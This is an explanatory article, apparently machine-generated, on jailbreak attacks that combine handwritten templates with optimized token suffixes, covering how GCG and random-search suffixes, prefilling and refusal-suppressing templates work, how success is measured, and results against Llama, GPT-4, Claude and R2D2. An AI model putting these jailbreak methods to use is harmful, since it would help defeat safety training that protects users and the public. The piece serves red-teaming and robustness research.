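# Jailbreaks that combine handwritten templates with optimized token suffixes

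## Templates, suffixes and how to tell whether they complement each other

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with fraud or violence. Users have written jailbreaks by hand since the first public chatbots appeared, and since 2023 researchers have also had programs that search for them with some reliability. Handwritten jailbreaks are usually templates, readable text that can be reused across requests and that frames a harmful request so that the model is less likely to refuse it. The search programs usually produce an optimized suffix, a short and mostly unreadable string of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) that the attacker adds to the end of the prompt. A hybrid attack combines a template and an optimized suffix in one prompt.

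Whether a template and a suffix complement each other affects how to make models more robust. If they exploit separate weaknesses, fixing one leaves the other open, and testers who try each alone will underestimate the risk. If they exploit the same weakness, one fix may address both. The combination could have a high success rate in either case, so that rate alone doesn't show whether the two parts complement each other.

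### Refusal training

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus (pretraining), then to follow instructions, and then to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes refusal training as a fine-tuning phase that steers the model toward responses people judge safe and toward refusing potentially harmful queries. The training set behind *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a defense, pairs harmful queries with refusals and ordinary instructions with helpful answers. It includes the helpful answers because a model could otherwise satisfy the training by refusing everything. The model therefore has to learn the boundary between the two kinds of request from a limited number of examples.

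*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal account of how attackers get around a model's refusals. The attacker wants an on-topic response to a prompt P that the model would refuse, and so submits a modified prompt P′. The attacker can only chat with the model, and cannot see its weights or edit the developer's instructions to it.

Refusal training is one of several safeguards. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining measures during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so a filter may still block a prompt that defeats the training. These combined defenses have slowed attacks but not stopped them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, though the time needed for some models rose from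 ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

### Templates

Templates vary in wording, but a few functions recur. Role-play gives the model a character who would not refuse. Rules on how to answer prescribe the reply's first words or forbid the phrases that usually begin refusals. A fictional or research framing gives the request a purpose that might make the content seem acceptable. Some templates include examples in which an assistant has already complied with a harmful request, so that complying again is the most likely continuation. One template can combine several of these functions. The main template of Andriushchenko and colleagues joins rules about the reply to a fictional and educational framing, and another of their templates relies on an example.

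An attacker needs only a chat window to use a template. However, *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (2024) notes that templates take manual effort to write and tailor, and that they depend on the target's ability to follow instructions. A model too weak to follow a complicated scenario will not act on it, and developers can train a stronger model against that type of scenario. Wei and colleagues saw both problems. Their most elaborate prompts failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it could not make sense of them. Role-play templates that often worked on GPT-4 almost never worked on Claude v1.3, and there is some evidence that its developer, Anthropic, had trained it to refuse harmful role-play.

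The distinction between handwritten templates and optimized suffixes is less sharp than the names suggest, because programs can write readable text too. *TASO* (2025) divides automatic attacks into those that optimize a suffix and those that optimize a template. The second group includes AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves new templates from handwritten ones. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) instead distinguish prompt-level attacks, which work through meaning, from token-level attacks, which search directly over strings. The contrast is greatest when a person wrote one part of the prompt and only a search would have produced the other.

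### Optimized suffixes

The standard method for finding a suffix is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) treats it as the foundation of the whole family. GCG leaves the harmful request exactly as it is and looks for the suffix that minimizes

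−log p(target opening | request, suffix).

The target opening is a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the quantity above, the loss, is a sum with one term per token. When the loss is near zero, the model is almost certain to begin its reply with the target. The objective does not include the harmful content that should follow. The method instead relies on an observation from handwritten jailbreaks that a model that starts by agreeing tends to carry on.

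Zou and colleagues chose a target opening of this length because both longer and shorter targets cause problems. A complete harmful answer is only one of many acceptable texts, and a suffix optimized to produce it would be tied to one request. If the target were only the first word, a suffix could make an agreeable first word more likely by changing the subject to something harmless. Restating the request in the target keeps the reply on topic.

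Suffixes are hard to optimize because tokens are discrete. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can change each pixel slightly in whatever direction helps, but a token can only be replaced with another token. At each step, GCG uses gradients to make a linear estimate of how each possible replacement at each position in the suffix would change the loss, then shortlists the most promising replacements for each position. Because the estimate is rough, GCG draws a batch of candidates from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix by one token, and runs the model on all of them to get their true losses. It keeps the best candidate and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in nearly the same way but fixed in advance which position to change at each step. In a test of how often each method could make Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, output an exact target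 string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

A suffix found for one request often fails on the next. Zou and colleagues therefore also ran the search on many requests and several models together, summing the losses, to find a more universal suffix, meaning one that works on requests it was not optimized for. Prompts found this way on small open models reached success rates of up to 84% on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on a version of Claude, all of which are long obsolete.

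Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so GCG can't be run directly on a closed model. Random search needs only the log-probabilities of output tokens, which some commercial interfaces have exposed. In the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues use, the program changes a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix and keeps the change only if it raises the log-probability of an agreeable first token. Without gradients, the program can't shortlist promising changes as GCG does, but each try takes little compute. It also optimizes for the one-word target that Zou and colleagues warned about. A template that dictates how the reply should open could plausibly make up for that, which would be one way the template and suffix depend on each other.

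Optimized suffixes also have weaknesses. According to *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates*, they depend on someone choosing a target phrase beforehand. The search for a suffix can also fail. When Najmuldeen and Mousavi ran GCG on versions of two open Llama models, the suffix succeeded on 44% and 54% of requests from two benchmarks for the older model and on 28% for the newer one. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* that the suffixes are easy for perplexity-based filters to detect because they don't look like text a person would type.

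Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) ).

If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage has a perplexity of 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, while a string of unrelated word fragments can score in the thousands.

### Why different attacks might add up

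Wei and colleagues proposed two ways refusal training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. One of the paper's test attacks tells the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. The model complies because it has learned not to refuse harmless instructions, and a refusal would be very unlikely text after such a phrase. On GPT-4, the attack worked for 22% of 32 harmful prompts, compared with 6% when a bare greeting replaced the agreement. A second attack, which forbids the usual language of refusal, worked for 25% of the prompts, and for none of them when its rules were inverted to encourage apology.

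Mismatched generalization is the other failure mode. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can interpret and answer some inputs that it has not learned to refuse. The paper's clearest case is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could decode it, and the Base64 attack worked on 34% of the prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not decode it, so the attack did not work on it.

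Stronger models still have failures of this second kind. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested language models on dangerous household tasks, first in text and then with the model controlling a robot. Refusal rates fell from 73% for users' text requests to between 18% and 25% under the various forms of robot control. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of the requests it received while controlling a physical robot.

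The two modes remain a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how GPT-4 or Claude was trained, and said that their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and tried to refine the same two explanations.

If the hypothesis is right, there is reason to expect the effects of different types of attack to add up. Suppose a role-play template pushes a model toward complying, but the model recognizes the request as harmful and narrowly favors refusing. Adding an unreadable suffix could make the prompt less like the refusal examples, which could weaken that recognition enough for the model to comply.

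This division is less clear in practice because GCG optimizes for an affirmative opening, not for unfamiliarity. A template with rules about the first words of the reply serves the same purpose. Both parts may therefore exploit competing objectives, by different means, and a suffix might add little to a good template. Or the effects might be cumulative, with the template making an affirmative opening likely enough for the search to succeed where it would otherwise stall. The two failure modes do not determine which of these happens.

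The first evidence on combinations came from handwritten attacks. Wei and colleagues combined the prescribed opening, the ban on refusal language and Base64 in one prompt, which succeeded on 56% of the 32 prompts for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude v1.3. No ingredient alone exceeded 34% on GPT-4 or 38% on Claude. Versions with more ingredients reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, and remained effective on a separate set of 317 prompts. The paper concluded that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against because there are so many of them. It did not compare the combined rates with those predicted from the ingredients' separate results.

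### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a model or rule that labels responses) labels the target's response as compliant. The rate can vary widely depending on which requests and which judge are used.

The success rate counts a request as successful if any attempt at it succeeds, so it rises with the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per try, which becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that rated another attack above GCG, by 89% to 31%, after allowing that attack 392 responses per request and GCG only one. When Chouldechova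 and colleagues sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

Early judges checked responses against lists of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the original GCG paper in counting a response as a success if it contained none of the stock refusals and apologies on a list. A useless response can pass that test. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate the request into little-used languages. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a language model following StrongREJECT, a rubric for rating how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 2.7%. Many of the keyword "successes" had just translated the request back into English. The choice of judge affected GCG's scores less, but still enough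 to reverse a conclusion. Against Llama 2, GCG scored 34% by keywords, 18% by the rubric and 4% by a trained classifier.

Better judges exist, but they still make mistakes. Mu (2026) checked six of them against human labels in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. On a set of difficult cases that excluded outright refusals, the best judge wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. The prompted judge of JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the responses it labelled as jailbreaks were not jailbreaks.

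The worst case for hybrid attacks is a judge whose errors depend on the type of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect this happens with unreadable suffixes, which may confuse the target into producing text that resembles compliance. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly passes. For example, if a suffix works on 25% of requests and the judge catches every success but also passes 20% of the failures, the measured rate will be 40%. If the same judge doesn't pass any failures on templates, the suffix will look stronger compared with templates than it is.

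### The four-cell comparison

Testing whether a template and a suffix complement each other requires four conditions: no attack, template only, suffix only, and both. All four must use the same model, requests, judge and number of tries. The no-attack condition is easy to skip, but its success rate can be far from zero, as the resampling results show.

Here is an invented case with 100 requests, all of which the model refuses when asked plainly.

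| | Without suffix | With suffix |
|---|---|---|
| **Without template** | 0% | 40% |
| **With template** | 30% | ? |

Suppose the template succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and the suffix on 40. A combined success rate above 40% would show that the combination is better than either part, but little else, because even two unrelated attacks together succeed on more requests than one. If the suffix works equally well on the 70 requests where the template fails, it succeeds on 40% of them, another 28, for a total of 58. In general, two parts that succeed independently with rates a and b should together reach 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), here 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. This independence benchmark uses the same formula as repeated tries, but with two different attacks instead of the same one twice. An attacker could expect the same 58% from sending the template and the suffix as two separate prompts.

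A hybrid result well above 58% suggests that the parts work better together. A result between 40% and 58% suggests that they overlap, succeeding on many of the same requests. Below 40%, one part interferes with the other. For example, a long template might weaken a suffix that was optimized without it.

Independence is a convention, though, and probably doesn't describe most attacks accurately. Some requests are easier than others for any attack, so the two sets of successes overlap more than independence predicts. In the example, trying both separately gets 40% if the suffix works on every request the template works on, 70% if no request falls to both, and 58% if the two are independent. Experimenters who keep the outcome for each request can instead count how many fell to at least one part. If responses do not vary from run to run, a hybrid rate above 70% is strong evidence that the parts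 complement each other, because some of those requests must have resisted both parts alone.

Small samples also limit these comparisons. Many jailbreak papers use 50 requests, which gives a measured rate of 58% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Wei and colleagues' figures for stacked prompts each come from only 32 prompts, so they support only weak conclusions. On GPT-4, the three ingredients scored 22%, 25% and 34% separately, which predicts 61% for the combination if they act independently. The combination scored slightly lower, at 56%. On Claude, the ingredients scored 0%, 16% and 38%, which predicts 48%, and the combination scored clearly higher, at 66%. The Claude result hints at a real interaction, but the GPT-4 result gives no sign of one, even though the combination scored more than twice as high as the typical ingredient.

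Strong attacks bring a different problem, the ceiling effect. If the template alone succeeds on 90% of requests and the suffix alone on 85%, independence predicts 98.5% for the hybrid, or about 49 requests out of 50. A perfect score would exceed that by only one request, so the results could not show whether the parts reinforce each other or merely fail on different requests. In the *Jailbroken* tests, one popular role-play template reached 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which left only one prompt out of 32 for a suffix to improve on. Researchers can avoid the ceiling by testing a more resistant model, allowing less time to search, or using a measure that can still improve, such as the number of queries before the first success.

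The result also depends on how the experimenter obtained the suffix in the "both" cell. Optimizing a suffix on the bare request and then pasting it into a template tests whether two finished attacks combine. If the template is already in place during optimization, the experiment tests whether it makes the search easier, and the resulting suffix may have no effect without the template. This second design is closer to what attackers do, but it puts different suffixes in the "both" and "suffix only" cells, so the comparison is fair only if both searches had the same budget.

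Papers that propose a new attack often leave out one of the four cells, usually the result for the borrowed part alone. Suppose a paper reports 30% success for a template and 75% for the template with a suffix. If the suffix alone would have reached 75%, the template adds nothing to it. If the suffix alone would have reached 10%, the combination does much better than the 37% expected if the two worked independently. The paper's reported figures would be the same in both cases. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report a synergy of this kind among three handwritten framings, with success rising from 14.3% to 71.4%. However, they tested only one of the three alone, so another might account for much of the rise by itself.

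## A handwritten template with a random-search suffix (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024)

Andriushchenko and colleagues built the best-known hybrid attack, which combines a template of rules with a suffix found by random search. Paper Digest, which ranks research papers by influence, placed their study tenth among the papers of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers have reused both the template and the ready-made suffixes.

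Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% success on nearly every model they attacked. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates are out of date. The comparisons between conditions are still useful because the authors ran many of their templates both with and without a suffix. However, they never ran the suffix without a template, and they gave no results for plain requests with neither.

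### Design

The attack uses one template for every request to a given model and runs random search to find a new suffix for each request. The main template surrounds the request with rules that set the reply's opening and layout, forbid common refusal phrases and tell the model to stay on the subject. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned these handwritten rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, measuring how each changed the log-probability of an agreeable first word. They chose which sentences to keep based on this log-probability, which random search later increases.

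The rule about staying on the subject guards against the drift that Zou and colleagues saw with one-word targets, but not always successfully. In a test on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used that length throughout. With suffixes as long as 60 tokens, models often began by agreeing and then answered an unrelated request. On Gemma, 60-token suffixes had the lowest success rate, even though another length was worse at making the agreeable word likely.

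The test used 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues assembled for GCG. Another team had chosen these 50 to be distinct from one another, because the full set contains many near-duplicates. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10, meaning a direct and complete answer, counted as a success. The Llama models ran with safety instructions from Meta, their developer, which make them harder to jailbreak.

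Andriushchenko and colleagues use self-transfer to help searches that stall. They first run the search on an easier request, one for which the model already gives the agreeable word a higher probability. They then use the resulting suffix, instead of the filler, as the starting point for harder requests on the same model, which saves many iterations. The suffix often works on a new request as is or with only a few more changes, even though the search optimized it for a single request.

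### Success rates with and without the search

| Model | Template only | Template + search | Template + search + self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B and 70B | 0% | not given | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B (shortened template) | 70% | 100% | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not given | 96% |
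| GPT-4o (default template) | 0% | slightly higher, no figure | not given |
| GPT-4o (customized template) | 72% | not given | 100% |

Adding the suffix raised the success rate on all these models. The gain was largest on Llama-3-8B, where the template alone never succeeded but the template with random search succeeded 50 times out of 50. The template alone reached 98% on Vicuna and 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which left little or no room for the suffix to improve the results.

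It is harder to tell whether the template adds anything to the suffix, because the study has no suffix-only result. We can still use the independence benchmark to calculate the success rate the suffix would need on its own to explain the combined rate. For Gemma-7B with plain search, that rate is 80%, because 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.8) = 84%. For GPT-4 Turbo, it is about 94%. If random search without a template could reach those rates, the hybrid would be no better than two independent attacks. That seems unlikely for GPT-4 Turbo, but the study did not test it.

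Llama-2-Chat-7B is the only model in the table for which the authors also list a suffix-only rate on the same kind of requests. They took that rate, 54% for GCG alone, from another team. The template alone scored 0%, so the independence benchmark is also 54%. The template with random search reached 50%, or 25 requests against GCG's 27. (The paper's text gives 48% where its tables give 50%, a difference of one request.) By this comparison, the combination gained nothing until the authors added self-transfer, which raised the rate to 100%.

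However, the comparison is weak evidence about the template's effect, because the two results come from different optimizers run by separate teams. Random search without the template might have scored well below 54%, in which case the template was already helping at 50%. The rise to 100% is also weak evidence for the template, because it came from a better starting point for the search. A suffix-only search could have started the same way and might have improved as much.

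Self-transfer may itself depend on the template. When every prompt to a model contains the same long list of rules, most of the text around a suffix stays the same from one request to the next, which may be why the suffix keeps working. With bare requests, almost all of the surrounding text changes. The study's results fit this explanation and a simpler one equally well, in which Llama-2 has a few generally effective suffixes that are hard to find from scratch.

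The 54% figure for GCG is also uncertain. In an appendix, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-Chat-7B with 100 requests from JailbreakBench and a stricter judge, and it succeeded on 3%. Their hybrid, with self-transfer, succeeded on 90%. They attribute the low GCG figure to the judge, which is plausible because the choice of judge also made a large difference to GCG's rate on Llama 2 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The hybrid looks like a strong synergy if the suffix alone succeeds on 3% of requests, but if that rate is 54%, the template with plain search looks like no improvement. In the same appendix, a popular handwritten role-play template, used without a search, succeeded on 0% of requests to Llama-2.

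A template with a 0% success rate may still help the suffix search. Suppose it raises the probability of an agreeable opening from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The model still refuses every request, so the success rate does not change, but a search that starts there has to raise the probability much less. Measuring the probability of the first word with and without the template, before the search begins, would be a better test of this effect than the success rate.

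### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o

The search's dependence on the template is easier to see on OpenAI's models. Random search works by improving a score, but OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. If the agreeable word was not among them, the search had no score to improve. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this only a minor obstacle, because a prompt could usually bring the word into the top 20. The readable text therefore made the search possible, so the two parts would complement each other in practice even if they exploited exactly the same weakness.

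The log-probabilities were also noisy. They varied even when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with randomness turned off as far as the settings allowed. A search that keeps small improvements will therefore sometimes keep a change that only seemed to help. The search still raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 28% to 96%.

On GPT-4o, the default template scored 0%, and adding random search barely helped. The default template also scored 0% on Llama-3-8B, but there random search raised the success rate to 100%. A template's success rate on its own is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with random search. For GPT-4o, the authors revised the template by hand, guided by log-probabilities on one example request, and split it between the system message (where developers normally put their instructions) and the user's message. The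 new template succeeded on 36 of 50 requests (72%) with no suffix, and on all 50 with random search and self-transfer.

### Transfer to Claude

Anthropic did not provide log-probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run random search on them. Instead, they placed a suffix optimized on GPT-4 in the same template and sent the result to Claude, with up to 100 tries per request. With the rules in the system message, the attack success rate was 100% on Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Retries account for some of that success, as the rate on Haiku was 68% after one try.

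An appendix also appears to give results for the template without a transferred suffix. The authors do not say outright that these runs had no suffix, but they present them as the baseline for a different attack that they describe as needing no search. The rates also differ so much from those of the transfer attack that the prompts were almost certainly different. If these runs had no suffix, the first two columns below compare the same template with and without one. All figures are for a single try with the rules in the system message.

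| Model | Template only | Template + transferred suffix | Prefilled opening only | Template + prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 72% | 82% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 34% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 64% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 36% | 100% |

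The suffix greatly increased the success rate on Haiku and the two Sonnet models, even though the authors had optimized it on another company's model. It made no difference on Claude 2.0. On Claude Instant 1.2 it appears to have made the attack less effective, as the success rate fell from 70% to 40%, too large a drop to attribute to chance with 50 requests. On Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, the GPT-4 judge found no successes in 100 tries per request. The template alone had also failed on both models.

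Where the rules go can matter as much as whether there is a suffix. When Andriushchenko and colleagues put the whole template in the user's message, the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 fell from 92% to 6% without the suffix and from 90% to 2% with it. On Claude 3 Sonnet, the success rate with the suffix rose from 70% to 86%.

The last two columns involve prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's interface at the time that let a customer write the first words of Claude's reply. An attacker could use it to write an agreeable opening directly instead of searching for a suffix that would make one likely. Here Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the template and prefilling both separately and together, so the comparison lacks only a no-attack baseline.

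On Claude 3 Sonnet, the template alone succeeded on 2% of requests and the prefilled opening alone on 34%. If the two worked independently, the combination would succeed on 35%, but it succeeded on 98%. The combination also exceeded the rate expected under independence on Haiku (96% against 64%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (100% against 67%) and Opus (76% against 64%). On the three oldest models, it matched or fell below that rate.

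On the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, the template still helped when the attacker had already written the opening of the reply, so it must do more than get the model to open agreeably. Something in it must affect what comes after the first words, perhaps the rule against changing the subject or the prescribed layout, which leaves the model a series of steps to fill in. The GPT-4 judge may favor replies laid out in complete steps because it looks for complete answers. But under the keyword judge, which ignores layout, the success rate on Claude 3 Sonnet was 30% for each part alone and 88% for both, far above the benchmark of 51%.

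### How far the judges agreed

Andriushchenko and colleagues inspected the responses by hand and found that the GPT-4 judge gave less than 5% false positives on most models, but around 20% on Claude 2.1. In the two examples they print, Claude agreed to the request and then repeated the template's outline without filling in the steps. The GPT-4 judge gave both replies 10 out of 10, and the keyword judge also counted both as successful jailbreaks.

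The template causes this error because it prescribes the form of a compliant answer, and a model can copy the form while leaving out the content. Here judges were misled by the readable template, whereas Chouldechova and colleagues worried that they would be too generous to unreadable suffixes. The error also means that the 100% success rate for prefilling on Claude 2.1, which took up to 100 tries, is probably too high.

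Andriushchenko and colleagues compared four judges on the strongest attack against each of ten models. With both GPT-4 and a Llama-3-70B judge, the attack success rate was 100% for every model. It ranged from 90% to 98% with the keyword judge and from 86% to 98% with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. For Llama-2-Chat-7B, the rates with these two judges were 90% and 88%. A lower rate is not necessarily more accurate, since the keyword judge can count a harmful answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase on the refusal list. The differences are too small to undermine the main result.

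The GPT-4 judge and the keyword judge sometimes disagreed widely. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried Llama-2-Chat-7B with a second template, which relies on an example of compliance and which they designed for R2D2, a model trained against optimized suffixes. With search and self-transfer, the success rate was 76% under the GPT-4 judge and 16% under the keyword judge. On Claude 2.1, a single try with a template and prefilling had a success rate of 14% under the GPT-4 judge and 68% under the keyword judge.

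The GPT-4 judge's scores also determined when an attack could stop. A search that continues until the judge awards a 10 can end on a real success or on a judging mistake, and the request counts as a success either way. Each additional time a difficult request is judged adds another chance for a mistake. This may partly explain why the hybrid's success rates fell to between 78% and 93% on the JailbreakBench requests, which were scored by a judge that had played no part in the search. Those figures are probably the fairer estimate of how well the attack worked.

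### A later assessment, including DeepSeek-V3

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tested 17 attacks on nine models under common conditions, and the hybrid attack had the highest average success rate, at 87%. They used 160 questions of their own and a judge that labels each response in three ways, which agreed with human annotators on about 95% of a sample. They also measured how often plain questions succeeded, which is one of the comparisons missing from the original study. They included GCG as a suffix-only attack, but did not test this template without a suffix.

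| Model | Plain question | GCG alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 31% | 56% | 88% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 39% | 51% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39% | 48% | 55% |

The plain questions did well because the set includes many that models hardly resist, such as requests for political campaign material. If the template and suffix worked independently, the template alone would have to succeed on about 73% of questions to explain the hybrid's 88% on Llama 2. In the original study, the template alone scored 0% on Llama 2, though with different requests. This suggests that the template and suffix strengthen each other, although the suffixes again came from different optimizers. Chu and colleagues also limited the hybrid to 50 steps per question, while GCG had 500. Reaching 88% in so few steps would be surprising without a warm start, so their runs may well have begun from suffixes found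 in the original study.

On Llama 3.1 the hybrid's advantage almost disappears, and in some categories it did worse than GCG alone. It succeeded on every question about political activities and undisclosed AI use, but the model answered most of those without a jailbreak. It failed on every question about malicious software, where GCG alone succeeded 60% of the time, and on every question about terrorist content and disinformation, where GCG succeeded about one time in five. Chu and colleagues suspect that strongly trained models react to the jailbreak text as well as to the question. Their results for ordinary templates support this, since the three handwritten templates they tested succeeded only 0% to 2% of the time on Llama 3, compared with 39% for plain questions. For some requests, the template may therefore have hurt more than the suffix helped. This is tentative, because each category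 had only ten questions and the researchers reused their settings from Llama 3.

Their transfer tests suggest that the template is the part that transfers between models. They built prompts on Vicuna and sent them unchanged to the other eight models. GCG's prompts succeeded 35% of the time, less than the 40% for plain questions. The hybrid's prompts succeeded 63% of the time overall and 99% of the time on GPT-3.5. The template alone had worked on nearly every request to Vicuna in the original study, so the search probably added little there, and most of what transferred was probably the readable text. This does not contradict the Claude results, where the suffix came from a long search on a much more resistant model.

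The newest model in the assessment was DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024. The hybrid succeeded on all 160 questions, but so did AIM, a role-play template that uses no suffix or search and had circulated online since the early days of ChatGPT. Plain questions succeeded 49% of the time. The 100% rate is therefore evidence that DeepSeek-V3's refusal training was weak, but it doesn't show whether a suffix adds to a template. Readable attacks have continued to work on the company's models. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a prompt that invents a user with special authorization succeeded 99.6% of the time.

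## R2D2, a model trained against optimized suffixes

R2D2 is a language model trained to refuse harmful requests that have optimized suffixes attached. This makes it useful for testing whether templates and suffixes exploit the same weakness. If they do, training against suffixes should also protect a model from templates. The results are mixed, because R2D2 refused nearly every request in one handwritten template but complied with nearly every request in another.

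### Training

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built R2D2 to show how a benchmark of attacks could help develop defenses. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of attack prompts, with poor results. One problem is that an attacker can run a new search against the fine-tuned model. Training on fresh suffixes would address this, but GCG took about 20 minutes to find one suffix for a model of R2D2's size, which is far too slow to repeat at every training step.

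Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with a suffix and a target opening, and improved the suffixes gradually. At each training step, the program drew eight requests from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on each suffix against the current model, then updated the model and returned the improved suffixes to the pool. Every 50 updates, it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The 500 updates used 20,000 GCG steps in total, or about 110 for each place in the pool. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

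Each update reduced the sum of three losses:

−log(1 − p(target opening | request, suffix)) − log p(refusal | request, suffix) + chat loss.

The first term is large when the model is likely to begin with the agreeable opening that GCG tries to elicit, so reducing it directly counters the attack. The middle term rewards a fixed refusal. The chat loss is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful.

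R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had only learned to predict text. The closest comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base with much of the same code. Zephyr's developers did not train it to refuse harmful requests, and it usually complies with them. The difference between the two models therefore includes both the effect of learning to refuse at all and any effect of training on suffixes. A third model, trained to refuse the same 180 requests without suffixes, would have separated these effects, but Mazeika and colleagues did not report one.

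### Success rates

The HarmBench tests used 400 text requests. Half are "standard" requests, which stand alone and resemble those in AdvBench. A quarter are "contextual" and refer to an accompanying passage, and the rest ask for copyrighted text.

| Attack | Zephyr, standard | R2D2, standard | R2D2, contextual | R2D2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% | 48.0% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 5.5% |
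| GCG suffixes from other models | 78.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten templates | 83.4% | 5.2% | 36.2% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 67.0% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 60.8% |

PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write readable prompts and revise them based on the target's replies. TAP explores several lines of revision at once. Both remained effective against R2D2, while GCG almost stopped working. Running GCG longer did not help, because it could not reach a low loss. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that R2D2 was less robust to attacks that differ from the one used in training, and suggested training on several kinds of attack.

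Andriushchenko and colleagues then attacked R2D2 with their own templates. The rule-based template they used on most models succeeded on 8% of requests by itself and on 12% with random search and self-transfer. Their in-context template, built on an example of compliance, succeeded on 90% by itself and on 100% with random search.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared these rates with HarmBench's overall figures of 6% for GCG, 48% for PAIR and 61% for TAP, which come from different requests and a different judge. They required a perfect score from GPT-4, whereas HarmBench's judge for most requests is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that accepts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if the result contains mistakes. HarmBench's overall figures also include copyright requests, which count as successes only if the model reproduces the protected text. Its standard requests are closer to AdvBench,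 and TAP reached 76.5% on them, so the in-context template's lead is smaller than it first appears.

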